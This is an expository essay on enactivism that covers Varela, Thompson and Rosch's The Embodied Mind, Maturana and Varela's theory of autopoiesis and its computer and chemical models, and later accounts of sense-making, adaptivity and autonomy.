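# The Embodied Mind and the origins of enactivism

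## What did The Embodied Mind argue, and against what?

Enactivism is the view that cognition is something a living being does with its body in its surroundings. Enactivists regard perceiving, remembering and thinking as activities like walking and grasping, rather than as building an inner picture of the world and calculating with it. Varela, Thompson and Rosch (1991) gave the view its first full statement in *The Embodied Mind*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* traces the word "enaction" to their book. Francisco Varela was a biologist who had moved into neuroscience, Evan Thompson a young philosopher, and Eleanor Rosch a psychologist who studied how people categorize things. They wanted a new account of cognition and a science of mind that included lived experience.

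### The computer model of the mind

In the 1980s cognitive science was a loose grouping of psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Its leading idea, drawn from the computer, was cognitivism, the view that thinking is computation over inner symbols that represent the world. A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. For example, a belief that the shop is open can be right or wrong.

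Cognitivists offered an answer to the old puzzle of how the meaning of a belief could move an arm. In a computer, every symbol has a physical form as well as a meaning. The machine responds only to the form, but its programmers ensure that each difference in meaning that matters to the task is also a difference in form, so the machine behaves as if it understood. Cognitivists proposed that brains work in the same way. Varela and colleagues date the proposal to two meetings in 1956 and grant that it was good for psychology, because behaviourists, who had dominated North American laboratories since the 1920s, had refused to look inside the organism at all. Varela and colleagues also point to a gap in the proposal, since programmers give a computer's symbols their meaning but nobody knows what would do that for symbols in a brain.

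Functionalism is the philosophy of mind that accompanies this picture. It defines a mental state by what it does, so different materials could realise the same belief, much as ink, chalk or voltages can represent the same number. It follows that one can study the mind with little regard for biology, and many cognitivists did.

Connectionists, the main dissenters by the late 1980s, replaced the symbols with networks of simple units that learn by changing the strength of the links between them. Under a rule that Donald Hebb suggested in 1949, a link grows stronger when the units at its two ends tend to be active together. After training on a set of patterns, such a network settles into a distinct overall state for each one, even if the pattern is noisy or part of the network is missing, as long as the patterns number no more than about 15 per cent of the units. Connectionists still took that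 overall state to represent something in the world. They disagreed with cognitivists about what carries a representation, whereas Varela and colleagues doubted that cognition is representation.

Some of the doubt came from artificial intelligence's trouble with common sense. Chess has a fixed board and fixed rules, so a programmer can specify every possible state. A programmer can't do this for driving through a city, because the list of things that matter, such as pedestrians, weather and local customs, has no natural end. The Embodied Mind concludes that this kind of know-how is the core of cognition, whereas cognitivists had treated it as a leftover problem to solve later. Cars now drive themselves in some cities using skills learned from data, so the argument counts more against writing knowledge out as explicit rules than against machines having know-how.

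### The four E's

Others shared Varela and colleagues' dissatisfaction. Philosophers and scientists now group the alternatives as "4E cognition", for embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the label to academic meetings in 2006 and 2007, where participants used it for approaches that opposed the same view.

- Cognition is embodied when features of the body outside the brain help to constitute it. Human eyes face forward, and their overlapping fields give good depth vision across about 135 degrees. A horse's eyes sit at the sides of its head, so the horse sees almost all round itself but has that overlap across only 65 to 80 degrees.
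- It is embedded when it depends causally on the surroundings, as long multiplication goes better with pen and paper.
- It is extended when something outside the agent is a part of the cognitive process itself. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up the address of a museum in the notebook he always carries.
- It is enacted when abilities to act help to constitute it. A table looks different from each side, and someone who walks round it keeps track of how its look changes with each step. For an enactivist that skill is part of seeing the table.

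The Embodied Mind contributed the "enactive" part of 4E cognition and an early statement of the "embodied" part. The idea of the extended mind comes from a 1998 essay by Andy Clark and David Chalmers and rests on different reasoning. They argue that Otto's notebook counts as memory because it plays the role that a brain process would normally play. This is a functionalist argument, and someone who ties the mind to the living body has no special reason to accept it.

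### Phenomenology and Buddhism

The book grew out of Varela and Thompson's friendship. They met in 1977 at a conference of an institute that Thompson's parents had founded, and Varela later lived with the family in Manhattan. Thompson recalls in *The Embodied Mind: An Introduction* that the two began writing in Paris in the summer of 1986, when he was a first-year doctoral student, and that Rosch joined them in 1989. By then Varela had spent a decade trying to get cognitive scientists and Buddhists to talk to each other. According to the book's acknowledgments, a 1979 conference on the subject went badly, and its organisers mainly learned how not to proceed.

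Varela and colleagues turned to Buddhism for a disciplined method of examining experience. They argue that a science of mind needs one, because if it leaves out experience it has lost its subject matter. The obvious Western candidate was phenomenology, the philosophical tradition of Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty that describes experience as it is lived. Husserl "bracketed" the everyday conviction that things exist independently and are as they seem, and then studied how they appear. Merleau-Ponty added that the body is both a physical structure and what each of us lives through, and Varela and colleagues took this double sense of "embodied" from him. But they complained that phenomenologists only theorised about experience, after the fact, and had no practice for training attention to it.

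Mindfulness meditation was such a practice. The meditator sits still, attends to the breath, notices when the mind has wandered and brings it back. Nineteenth-century psychologists also trained people to observe their own minds, but their laboratories never agreed on the results, which raises the worry that meditators' reports are no more reliable. The Embodied Mind replies that those observers were thinking about their experience in terms supplied by the laboratory's theory, whereas meditators learn to drop such habits. This is only partly reassuring, since Buddhist teachers have doctrines too. The book itself remarks that a student who reports something drastically deviant may have to look again, though it adds that the same is true of science students.

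Buddhism also supplied part of the theory. Buddhist teachers hold that no fixed self lies behind experience, and The Embodied Mind presents cognitive science as reaching the same result when it broke the mind down into many unconscious processes. The book took the idea of groundlessness from the Madhyamaka, or "middle way", school. People look for a foundation either outside, in a ready-made world, or inside, in a self, and when both searches fail they conclude that everything is illusion. The book rejects that conclusion in the title of its last part, "Worlds without Ground", which means that a world of experience can be orderly and shared without an absolute foundation.

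### What enaction means

The definition has two parts. The first is that "perception consists in perceptually guided action". A cognitivist who studies vision asks how the brain recovers the properties of a scene from the image in the eye. An enactivist asks how a creature guides its actions in a situation that its own movements keep changing. The second part is that "cognitive structures emerge from the recurrent sensorimotor patterns" that make this guidance possible. To support this, The Embodied Mind draws on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who described how infants develop the idea of lasting objects through repeated cycles of looking, reaching and grasping. It also cites Rosch's own finding that people most readily call what they are sitting on a "chair", rather than "furniture" or an "armchair". "Chair" is the most general of these categories whose members people handle with similar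 movements.

The Embodied Mind presents enaction as a middle way between realism and idealism, and compares their dispute to the question of whether the chicken or the egg came first. Realists hold that the world comes first, with settled properties that the mind recovers, while idealists hold that the mind comes first and projects a world according to its own laws. Both assume that the mind's role is to represent, but they disagree about whether representation runs from world to mind or from mind to world. The book argues instead that perceiver and world specify each other.

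The Embodied Mind moves between a weaker and a stronger version of this claim, and its evidence does not support them equally well. For the weaker version, it quotes a long passage in which Merleau-Ponty says that an organism, through its receptors and its movements, chooses the physical stimuli to which it will be sensitive. On this reading, the stimuli already exist, and the organism divides them into those that matter to it and those that do not. Other passages go further and deny that cognition can ever be of a world independent of the knower.

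### Colour

Colour is the book's longest example. In a full scene, the colour a patch appears to have depends on more than the light it reflects. A patch seen alone looks green roughly when it sends mostly middle-wavelength light to the eye. Within a scene, it still looks green when a change of lighting makes it reflect more long-wave and short-wave light than middle-wave, and two patches that reflect the same light can differ in colour if their surroundings differ. In one demonstration, two projectors throw identical black, white and grey checkerboards onto a single screen, one of them through a red filter. With the slides aligned, the screen shows shades of pink. Turning one slide by 90 degrees makes yellow, blue and green squares appear as well, though one would expect from the physics only more pink.

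The explanation lies in how the visual system compares signals. The human retina has three types of cone cell, most sensitive at wavelengths of about 560, 530 and 440 nanometres (long, middle and short, or L, M and S). On the standard theory, later cells combine their outputs into three channels:

- brightness: L + M + S
- red or green: L − M
- yellow or blue: (L + M) − S

The second channel cannot signal red and green at once, so nobody sees a reddish green. Orange is possible because one channel can signal red while another signals yellow.

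A realist can reasonably reply that colour may simply be reflectance, the percentage of light a surface reflects at each wavelength, and that the brain makes its comparisons to recover it. Reflectance stays the same when the lighting changes. Varela and colleagues answer that reflectances lack the structure that colours have, because no reflectance excludes another as red excludes green, and none is "pure" in the way that some yellows are. People also see colour where there is no surface, in the sky, in afterimages and in dreams. These strong points show that the order among colours depends heavily on the perceiver. Varela and colleagues also claim that what counts as a surface depends on the perceiver, but they support this less well. They show that a visual system has to work to pick out surfaces, which is compatible with the surfaces having been there already.

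The Embodied Mind also supports its case with the colour vision of other animals. The colours that squirrels and rabbits can tell apart can be described in two dimensions, while humans need three. Goldfish, pigeons and ducks have four-dimensional colour vision, and pigeons' may even be five-dimensional. A goldfish's colour distinctions do not all fit into a three-dimensional space, so it does not simply see our colours and some extra ones. To help readers imagine an extra dimension, the book suggests adding a rate of flicker to every colour, so that "pink" would no longer name one colour and one would have to say "rapid pink". None of these systems is the correct one. Each has been good enough for its lineage to survive, which the book insists is all that evolution requires.

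Colour is not private or arbitrary either. When Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared more than ninety languages in 1969, they found at most eleven basic colour categories, and speakers of different languages nearly always picked the same best example of each. Rosch found that the Dani of New Guinea, who had two basic colour words, still remembered the central colours more easily than the marginal ones. Language does make some difference. English speakers exaggerate the distance between shades near the boundary of green and blue, but speakers of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico with one word for both colours, do not.

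### The kittens

The book illustrates the tie between perception and action with an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They reared ten pairs of kittens in the dark and gave them light only in an apparatus that held one pair at a time. One kitten walked about, and its movements carried the other, which received equivalent visual stimulation while riding passively. Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens put out their paws on approaching a surface, avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", and blinked normally. The active kittens did all three, and the passive kittens failed. Varela and colleagues conclude that animals see objects by guiding action visually, not by extracting features from an image.

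The result supports a weaker claim than that. Held and Hein were testing whether a young animal, as it develops, has to link what it senses with its own movements, or whether linking one sensation with another is enough. Their experiment favours the first account but doesn't show what the movement produces. A cognitivist can say that the active kittens used their movements to calibrate an inner map of space, and that the passive ones had no chance to. The tests also measured visually guided behaviour, so they don't establish how much the passive kittens saw.

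A second case also shows the importance of a person's own movement, and it bears more directly on experience because people could report what changed. Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that turned video camera images into patterns of vibration on a blind person's skin. When the camera moved without the wearers' control, they felt only the vibrations. After a few hours of directing it themselves, they began to perceive objects out in front of them.

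### Bittorio

The last example is Bittorio, a toy cellular automaton made up of a ring of cells, each on (1) or off (0). At every tick all the cells update together, and each cell's new state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. That gives eight possible situations, so eight digits specify a rule. Left alone, most rings become uniformly on or off, form stable stripes or repeat in a cycle, but a few never settle into a pattern.

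Varela and colleagues then drop the ring into a random soup of 0s and 1s. Whenever a cell bumps into a digit, it takes on that digit's value. Under the rule 10010000, a single bump switches the whole ring from one stable pattern to another, and a second bump at the same cell switches it back, so only an odd number of bumps there leaves a lasting change. Under the rule 01101110, only two bumps in a row at the same place have a lasting effect. Nobody programmed either ring to detect odd sequences or pairs. The distinction comes from the ring's operational closure combined with its structural coupling. Operational closure means that the ring's processes depend on one another and not on instructions from outside. Structural coupling is the history of encounters in which the surroundings trigger changes in the ring but do not dictate them. The authors say that Bittorio "enacts" a minimal domain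 of significance out of a background that contains none.

The example was already a few years old. In *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, Varela (1988) explained that people readily accepted self-organising networks but found the origin of meaning mysterious. He wanted a case with nothing hidden in it. Later work has used richer models. *Bittorio revisited* (2019) analyses a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, a computer simulation. For small enough grids, it derives all the lives a glider can lead.

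"Significance" is too strong a word for what Bittorio has, because nothing it encounters makes it better or worse off. A lamp with a push-button switch also distinguishes odd from even numbers of presses, but one would hardly say that odd numbers matter to the lamp. The Embodied Mind concedes part of this. It denies that so simple a system experiences a world, and offers Bittorio only as a minimal case of distinctions that nobody put in from outside. Bittorio does illustrate such distinctions clearly.

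### Dennett's review, and second thoughts

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who worked within the tradition the book attacked, hosted Thompson at Tufts University while the book was in its late stages. Dennett (1993), in *Review of F. Varela, E. Thompson and E. Rosch, The Embodied Mind*, called the book the best-informed radical critique of cognitive science to date but did not join its call for a revolution. He asked how much of the "enacted" world the organism really contributes. Living things made the atmosphere what it is, but a biologist can nearly always treat its composition as a constant. Colours likewise evolved together with colour vision, but no animal changes the colour of a berry by looking at it. Dennett suspected that research could go on much as before once everyone had accepted the point about co-evolution.

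Dennett also doubted that an account of the mind could do without representation. The book's model of good practice was Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots without inner maps. Dennett wrote that past the simplest creatures, "something awfully like representation is going to have to creep in". The book has no detailed answer to this. Its best examples concern perception and movement, and it offers much less on how someone plans next year's holiday or thinks about a city they have never seen.

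In *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, Thompson (2025) still describes the enactive approach as a way out of a "hopeless representationalism". If everything we perceive belongs to a model in the brain, he argues, then so does the brain itself, which leaves the theory without its physical basis. He is more critical of other parts of the book. The revised edition came out in January 2017, with the text almost unchanged and new introductions by the two surviving authors. Thompson wrote then that rereading the book had shown him several shortcomings that had to be left behind. One was the 1991 text's portrayal of Husserl as a solitary theorist who ignored both the body and other people, which Thompson came to regard as a misreading.

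## What is autopoiesis, and why did its authors call it cognition?

Operational closure and structural coupling, the two ideas behind Bittorio, came from biology. Varela had worked them out in Chile in the early 1970s with his former teacher, the neurobiologist Humberto Maturana, as part of a theory of what makes something alive. Its central term is autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the components and the boundary that keep the network going. Maturana and Varela thought this was enough to define life. They also thought that every living thing engages in cognition, even without a nervous system, and enactivists inherited a version of that claim.

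### Frogs, pigeons and the closed nervous system

Maturana began with vision. "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), which he wrote with Jerome Lettvin, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, reported recordings from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. One kind of fibre fired when a small dark object moved into view, as a fly might, but stayed quiet when the object moved together with its background. In his introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana recalled that the team had simply assumed an objective world outside the frog, about which its eyes gathered information.

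Maturana came to doubt this through studying colour. In 1964 he, Gabriela Uribe and Samy Frenk started looking for the retinal activity that goes with each colour. But many different mixtures and arrangements of light give people the same experience of colour, so they stopped trying to match the retina's activity to the light and matched it to the colour a person reports seeing. Maturana says that this let them generate the whole range of colours people experience. It also required them to treat the nervous system as closed, meaning that its own structure and activity determine what it does next, while light only triggers the change.

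Maturana thought that older experiments pointed the same way. In the early 1940s, a biologist named Stone had rotated the eyes of salamanders. A salamander whose eye has healed upside down snaps downwards at food above it, and keeps doing so. The food's position hasn't changed, so the direction of the snap must depend on the animal's wiring.

This evidence does not fully support Maturana's conclusion. The structure of every physical thing determines how it responds. A doorbell rings because of how it is wired, and the finger on the button only triggers the ring, yet the ring is still good evidence of a visitor. A nervous system could likewise determine its own responses and still carry information about what triggered them. A cognitivist can also easily describe the salamander as having an inaccurate representation of where the food is.

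Maturana then claimed that nothing in the operation of the nervous system distinguishes perception from hallucination. He therefore stopped asking how an organism gets information about its environment, and instead asked how it comes to have a structure that lets it operate adequately there. That is a good question even for someone who thinks the nervous system carries information, and it led him from studying vision to studying life in general.

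### A word from Don Quixote

Maturana also taught biology to medical students in Santiago, who kept asking him what had stayed the same in living things since life began. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living thing was. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Randall Beer calls such a list the "characteristics" answer and contrasts it with the "components" answer, which lists the materials that living things contain. Maturana wanted to explain how the components are related, and in 1969 he proposed that they produce one another in a circle.

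Varela remarked that if this circular organisation was sufficient, they should be able to describe it more formally. He and Maturana set to work but disliked the phrase "circular organisation". Around 1971 Maturana was talking to a friend, José Bulnes, about an essay on Don Quixote, who has to choose between the path of arms (*praxis*, action) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, production). The conversation led Maturana to the word "autopoiesis", which he liked because it had no history.

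Several publishers and journals turned down the English manuscript that followed. A Chilean university press published it in Spanish in 1972, and a short English paper with a computer model appeared in the journal *BioSystems* in 1974.

### What counts as autopoietic

In that paper, Varela, Maturana and Uribe's *Autopoiesis* (1974), the definition has two clauses. The network's components must take part in the same network of production that produced them, and they must make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist. Varela later turned this into three criteria that one can check:

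1. The system has a semipermeable boundary, which lets some molecules through and holds others back.
2. Reactions inside the boundary produce the boundary's components.
3. The reactions inside also regenerate the system's other components, under conditions that the boundary maintains.

A bacterium meets all the criteria for autopoiesis. Its membrane lets nutrients in and keeps enzymes inside, the enzymes build new membrane, and other reactions inside the cell replace the enzymes. If the membrane tears, the contents leak out and the reactions stop.

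A virus has a coat that separates inside from outside, but no reactions inside the coat rebuild it. The cell it infects makes the parts of new viruses. A computer's case came from a factory, and its operation produces calculations, not new chips or casing. Varela, Maturana and Uribe call such systems allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. They put the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, in the same class. Other ribosomes made its proteins, and it does not produce itself.

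Reproduction is deliberately left out of the definition, since a mule cannot reproduce but is plainly alive. Varela, Maturana and Uribe add that a unit must exist before it can be reproduced, so reproduction cannot be part of what makes it a unit.

McMullin, an engineer who later rebuilt the 1974 model, distinguishes autopoiesis from collective autocatalysis, in which a set of molecules speed up one another's formation. A rock pore could keep such a set concentrated, but an autopoietic network has to make whatever confines it, and this may allow two networks with identical chemistry to be separate individuals.

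### Organisation, closure and coupling

Living things change all the time, so Maturana and Varela needed a way to say what stays the same. They distinguish a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the actual components and all the relations between them. Giving a bicycle a new aluminium frame changes its structure but not its organisation. A cell continually replaces its molecules, but it remains an autopoietic system as long as its network keeps producing itself. A cell that has lost this organisation is dead, even if all its molecules are still present.

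A cell is operationally closed, meaning that the processes in its network depend on one another, but it still takes in food and energy and gets rid of waste. Because of this exchange, autopoiesis does not breach the second law of thermodynamics, though Luisi (2014) notes that it can look like a perpetual motion machine.

Montévil and Mossio (2015) object that the theory never makes closure explicit enough, given that matter and energy pass through living systems. They distinguish the flow of material from the things that channel it, and look for closure only among the things that channel it, such as enzymes and membranes. *Genealogies of organizational closure* still describes the concept as theoretically elusive.

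Structural coupling refers to the cell's relations with its surroundings, which trigger changes in the cell but don't determine what those changes are, as Etxeberria explains in *Autopoiesis and Natural Drift* (2004). For example, when lactose reaches the gut bacterium *E. coli* and no better sugar is available, the cell starts to make the enzymes that digest it. Lactose has no such effect on a bacterium that lacks the genes for those enzymes. As *E. coli* ferments the sugar, it makes its surroundings more acidic, which triggers further changes in the cell. Over a long series of such encounters, the cell and its surroundings change together. Maturana notes that this happens to anything, living or not, that can change its structure without losing its organisation. An organism is distinctive because the organisation it has to keep is autopoiesis.

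### A cell on a grid

The 1974 model was meant to show autopoiesis in something simpler than any known organism. It consists of a square grid containing three kinds of particle: plentiful substrate, one or more catalysts, and links, which are absent at the start. At each time step the program does the following.

- **Motion.** Particles move at random to neighbouring squares. Links and catalysts push substrate aside, and a catalyst can also push a free link.
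- **Production.** If two adjacent squares beside a catalyst both hold substrate, the two particles become one link. This leaves an empty square that other substrate can enter.
- **Bonding.** A link can bond to at most two others, at an angle of no less than 90 degrees, so links form chains without branches. Bonded links cannot move.
- **Decay.** Every link, bonded or free, has the same small chance of disintegrating back into substrate.

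Sometimes a chain closes into a ring with a catalyst inside. Substrate can pass through the ring, but links and catalysts cannot, so the catalyst keeps receiving raw material and the links it produces stay inside. When a link in the ring decays, a free link can drift into the gap and bond to the loose ends. By keeping new links nearby, the ring makes possible the repairs that preserve it.

Decay limits how large a ring can be. Varela, Maturana and Uribe report that a ring needs roughly ten links to enclose any space and that each link's chance of decay has to be below about 0.01 per step. At 0.01, a ring of ten links has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, of losing at least one link at each step, so it breaks about once every ten steps. A ring of twenty breaks nearly twice as often, but the catalyst can still make only one new link per step.

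The printed rules omitted part of the model, but for more than twenty years readers took them to be complete. When McMullin (1997) tried to reimplement the model, he found significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the published results. Varela gave him some old documentation and FORTRAN IV code, which contained a rule that no description of the model had included. McMullin and Varela (1997) call this rule chain-based bond inhibition and report that it is critical to the result.

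The rule stops a free link from bonding while it is next to links in the middle of a chain. Without it, the links that the catalyst makes inside the ring soon bond to one another. Bonded links cannot move, so they clog the interior, and none is free to repair the ring when it breaks. With the rule, links inside a small ring are nearly always close enough to the wall to stay free. When a wall link decays, a free link that reaches the gap bonds with the two loose ends, which do not inhibit it.

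The rule is as local as the others, so it does not give the program a plan of the finished cell. But the 1974 paper omitted it from its list of the properties the components needed, which named only specific interactions, linkage, mobility and decay. Self-repair therefore depended on an undocumented detail of the program. In a companion report, McMullin (1997) set the printed algorithm aside and built a new version that keeps only the general behaviour of the original. The new version is called SCL, after substrate, catalyst and link.

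The catalyst is also a difficulty, because nothing in the model produces it. The 1974 paper ends with a six-point test for autopoiesis, and the last point makes an exception for permanent components that the others need. Without that exception, the ring would fail the test. In *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, von Kamp (2002), one of McMullin's doctoral students, concluded that the entities in the original model are not autopoietic, although those in his extended version are. He also found the concept of autopoiesis too ambiguous to be a good starting point for defining life. The model shows how a boundary and the reactions inside it can sustain each other, but it is weaker evidence that a network can produce everything it depends on.

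### Growth, death and soap

Pier Luigi Luisi, a chemist in Zurich, looked for autopoiesis in test tubes. His minimal cell needs only two reactions. One turns a nutrient that enters the cell into S, the molecule that forms the cell's boundary, and the other breaks S down into waste.

Suppose the boundary has 1,000 molecules of S and 1 per cent of them decay each minute, a loss of 10. If the cell also makes 10 a minute, the boundary stays the same size, though after 100 minutes only about 370 of the original molecules remain. If the cell makes 15 a minute, the boundary grows and may eventually divide. If it makes 5, the boundary shrinks until it can no longer close, and the cell dies.

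Where the boundary itself helps the first reaction along, production rises with its size. If *N* is the number of boundary molecules, *g* the rate of production per molecule and *d* the rate of decay, then

d*N*/d*t* = (*g* − *d*)*N*

If *g* is 1.5 per cent a minute and *d* is 1 per cent, the boundary doubles in about 140 minutes. If *g* is 0.5 per cent instead, the boundary halves in the same time.

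Luisi's group produced this behaviour with soaps. In 1992 they reported work on micelles, tiny balls of soap molecules with their oily tails turned inwards. They placed an oily precursor of the soap on alkaline water, which slowly split it to form soap. Once there was enough soap to make micelles, the micelles took up more of the precursor and sped up its conversion, so their number rose faster and faster. The group later did the same with vesicles, hollow spheres that, like cells, have a double-layered membrane with water inside. In 2001 they added a second reaction that destroyed the membrane molecules. By changing the balance of the two reactions, they could make the vesicles grow, hold steady or decay.

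These are real chemical systems that make more of their own boundary, a process the grid model could only simulate. But it is doubtful that they meet the second of Varela's criteria, production by reactions inside the boundary. A micelle has almost no interior, and in the vesicles the precursor splits in or at the membrane, while the water inside contains no network that makes anything. The 1974 paper had called for an experiment with a vesicle whose membrane components come from reactions that run only under the concentrations the membrane maintains. In Luisi's flasks, by contrast, the precursor also splits without vesicles, though more slowly.

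### From living to knowing

Maturana and Varela hold that "living as a process is a process of cognition". Their argument starts from the closure of the nervous system and extends that idea to the whole organism. An organism's structure determines which events can affect it and what changes they trigger. It stays alive only while those changes preserve its autopoiesis, so a living organism is always acting adequately in the surroundings it can interact with. Maturana takes knowledge to be effective action in some domain, as judged by an observer, so an organism shows knowledge for as long as it lives. A nervous system lets an organism do more, but organisms without one also have cognition.

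The argument is valid if one accepts its definition of knowledge, but the conclusion depends mostly on that definition, and knowing something ordinarily means more than having survived. Maturana and Varela also say that purposes, goals and functions belong to an observer's description and not to the organism. On that view, a bacterium that swims towards sugar isn't trying to get anything, and it is hard to see what makes its action a success for the bacterium itself.

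*Synthetic cell research* proposes that biologists build very simple chemical cells to explore where life and cognition begin and how they are related. Such cells could show which abilities appear together, but not whether the simplest of those abilities should be called cognition.

Luisi noticed that Varela's three criteria do not mention cognition. In 2004 he and the philosopher Michel Bitbol argued that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient, and that life also needs a minimal form of cognition. They agreed with Maturana and Varela that cognition involves interacting with an environment rather than representing it, but they required a specific kind of interaction, which they described in Piaget's terms. A bacterium assimilates by taking up the molecules that its metabolism uses. It can also accommodate by changing its metabolism when it meets an unfamiliar molecule. A soap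 vesicle takes up its precursor and grows, but it has no metabolism to adjust. Bitbol and Luisi therefore counted it as autopoietic but neither cognitive nor alive. According to von Kamp, Luisi had claimed in 1993 that self-reproducing micelles are alive.

This counterexample works only if the vesicle is autopoietic. Someone who reads the second criterion strictly can deny this and continue to equate autopoiesis, life and cognition.

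*The embodied transcendental* describes a mathematical model by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart that is harder to dismiss. A chemical, A, seeps through a membrane and combines in pairs inside to form B. The membrane's own components, C, catalyse this reaction. Some of these components decay and leave holes, and any B that touches the edge of a hole turns into C and helps to fill it. This network makes its catalyst as well as its boundary, so it avoids the weakness of the 1974 model. It can maintain itself until the holes become too many or too large, and then it collapses. It does nothing differently when collapse is near, since repairs still depend on a B bumping into an edge. Bourgine and Stewart call a system cognitive only if what it senses triggers specific actions that keep it viable, so by their standard the membrane is autopoietic but not cognitive.

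*Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks* (2022) reaches a similar view from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. It applies the law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. For example, a cell that can be killed by heat or salt must respond differently to each if they need different remedies. The paper defines cognition as this ability to recognise and compensate for disturbances, and adds that it works better when a system learns to anticipate them. It denies that the resulting predictive model is an objective representation, because the system has no direct access to the world and its internal processes need not mirror external ones. But a weather forecast doesn't mirror the atmosphere either, and it can still be wrong. If a cell's anticipation of salt can be wrong in the same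 way, it is close to what cognitivists mean by a representation.

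## How does staying alive give an organism a meaningful world?

Varela came to think that he and Maturana had been wrong to treat purposes as something only an observer attributes to an organism. Enactivists who follow him say that every organism engages in sense-making, meaning that it regulates its dealings with the world by what matters to its survival. If they are right, meaning began with life and doesn't depend on brains or language.

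### From observer's purposes to real ones

Varela introduced the term "sense-making" in a talk at Stanford University in September 1981. Thompson, in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, quotes the talk's claim that in the living world order is "inseparable from the ways in which living beings make sense". *The Embodied Mind* does not use the term, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but Varela returned to the idea in papers of 1991 and 1997. He often said that living is sense-making, although Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, cannot recall him writing those exact words. "Sense" here means both significance and direction. For an organism that feeds on sugar, for example, sugar is worth having and lies in a particular direction.

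This put Varela at odds with a view of purpose that goes back to Immanuel Kant. In 1790 Kant observed that the parts of an organism produce one another and serve the whole. He thought that people have to understand organisms in terms of purposes, and doubted that a Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass mechanically. Yet, as *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* points out, he also denied that purposes can legitimately explain living things. Many later biologists likewise spoke of organisms "as if" they had purposes. Weber and Varela's *Life after Kant* (2002), published after Varela's death, argued that purpose is a real feature of organisms and inseparable from the process by which a living thing establishes its identity. This reversed the position Varela had once shared with Maturana.

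Weber and Varela drew on Hans Jonas, a student of Martin Heidegger whose book *The Phenomenon of Life* appeared in 1966. Jonas started from metabolism. An organism constantly replaces its matter, so it does not depend on any particular molecules, but it has to keep finding new ones or die. Jonas called this "needful freedom" and thought it already includes a concern for continuing to exist. For him, this concern is part of how a self-producing thing exists, not a separate mental state such as worry.

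### A bacterium in search of sugar

The resulting argument has four steps:

1. A cell that produces itself makes itself an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
2. The individual lasts only as long as it keeps producing itself, so it can cease to exist.
3. Some conditions help it to continue and others threaten it, so they are better or worse for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks.
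4. The cell therefore has a point of view from which things matter.

Enactivists usually illustrate this with a bacterium that swims by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. When the flagella turn in coordination, they form a propeller and the cell "runs" in a straight line. When they lose coordination, the cell tumbles at random. During a run, the cell detects whether the sugar level is rising or falling over time. It keeps going if the level is rising, but if the level is falling, it tumbles and sets off in whatever direction it then faces.

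Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, in runs that last three seconds when the sugar around it is increasing and one second when it is decreasing. After one run straight up the gradient and one straight down, the cell is 40 micrometres closer to the source. It can make this progress without a map of where the sugar is.

Thompson argues that sucrose is food because there are cells that live on it, not because of its molecular structure alone. The molecules must already be able to form a gradient and enter the cell, so he does not conclude that cells invent their surroundings. He recalls that while he and Varela were writing *The Embodied Mind*, he worried about Varela's habit of saying that an organism enacts its world. He kept rewriting such sentences to say that the coupling of organism and environment enacts it. This avoided suggesting idealism but left open what the organism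 itself contributes. Thompson later answered that organism and environment influence each other, but only the organism adjusts the relationship to its own ends, as a bird does when gliding on the wind.

A sceptic might see nothing here but a detector wired to a propeller. For decades biologists did study bacterial swimming on the assumption that a cell follows a gradient whether or not it needs food. Di Paolo and Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, cite evidence that this assumption often fails:

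- Some species ignore chemicals that excite the same sensors as a nutrient but that the cell cannot metabolise.
- Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the cell from swimming towards that attractant, but not towards others.
- The presence of another usable chemical can stop it from pursuing any of the attractants tested.

In 2010 Matthew Egbert and colleagues reproduced such behaviour in computer models where metabolism regulates swimming. This is good evidence that self-maintenance and behaviour are closely linked in some bacteria. It does not settle whether anything matters to the bacteria, because the models describe the link only in terms of chemistry and movement.

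### Why autopoiesis was not enough

The argument also doesn't explain why an organism that can die would find some conditions better than others. A system is either autopoietic or not. A bacterium with food for a day and one whose food will run out in a minute are both producing themselves, so by that standard they are doing equally well. The original theory needs an addition before it can explain sense-making, as Di Paolo argued in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005).

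Ezequiel Di Paolo adds adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect and correct its own drift towards breakdown. If we picture the conditions a cell can survive as a region with an edge, an adaptive cell registers whether it is getting closer to the edge and acts to move away. Bourgine and Stewart's self-repairing membrane lacks this ability. Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem partly independent of the processes it regulates, so a cell whose reactions merely slow down as food runs out is not yet regulating anything.

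Adaptivity explains how a system can respond to better and worse conditions. Enactivists also use the idea of autonomy to say which systems have an existence of their own to protect. Di Paolo and Thompson describe a test in which a scientist interferes with one process at a time and sees which others stop. For example, turning down a thermostat only changes a room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioner stops the regulation, so the power supply is an enabling condition. A set of processes is operationally closed if every process in it enables, and is enabled by, another process in the set. Sunlight enables photosynthesis, but plants do not enable the sun, so the sun is not part of the plant's operationally closed network.

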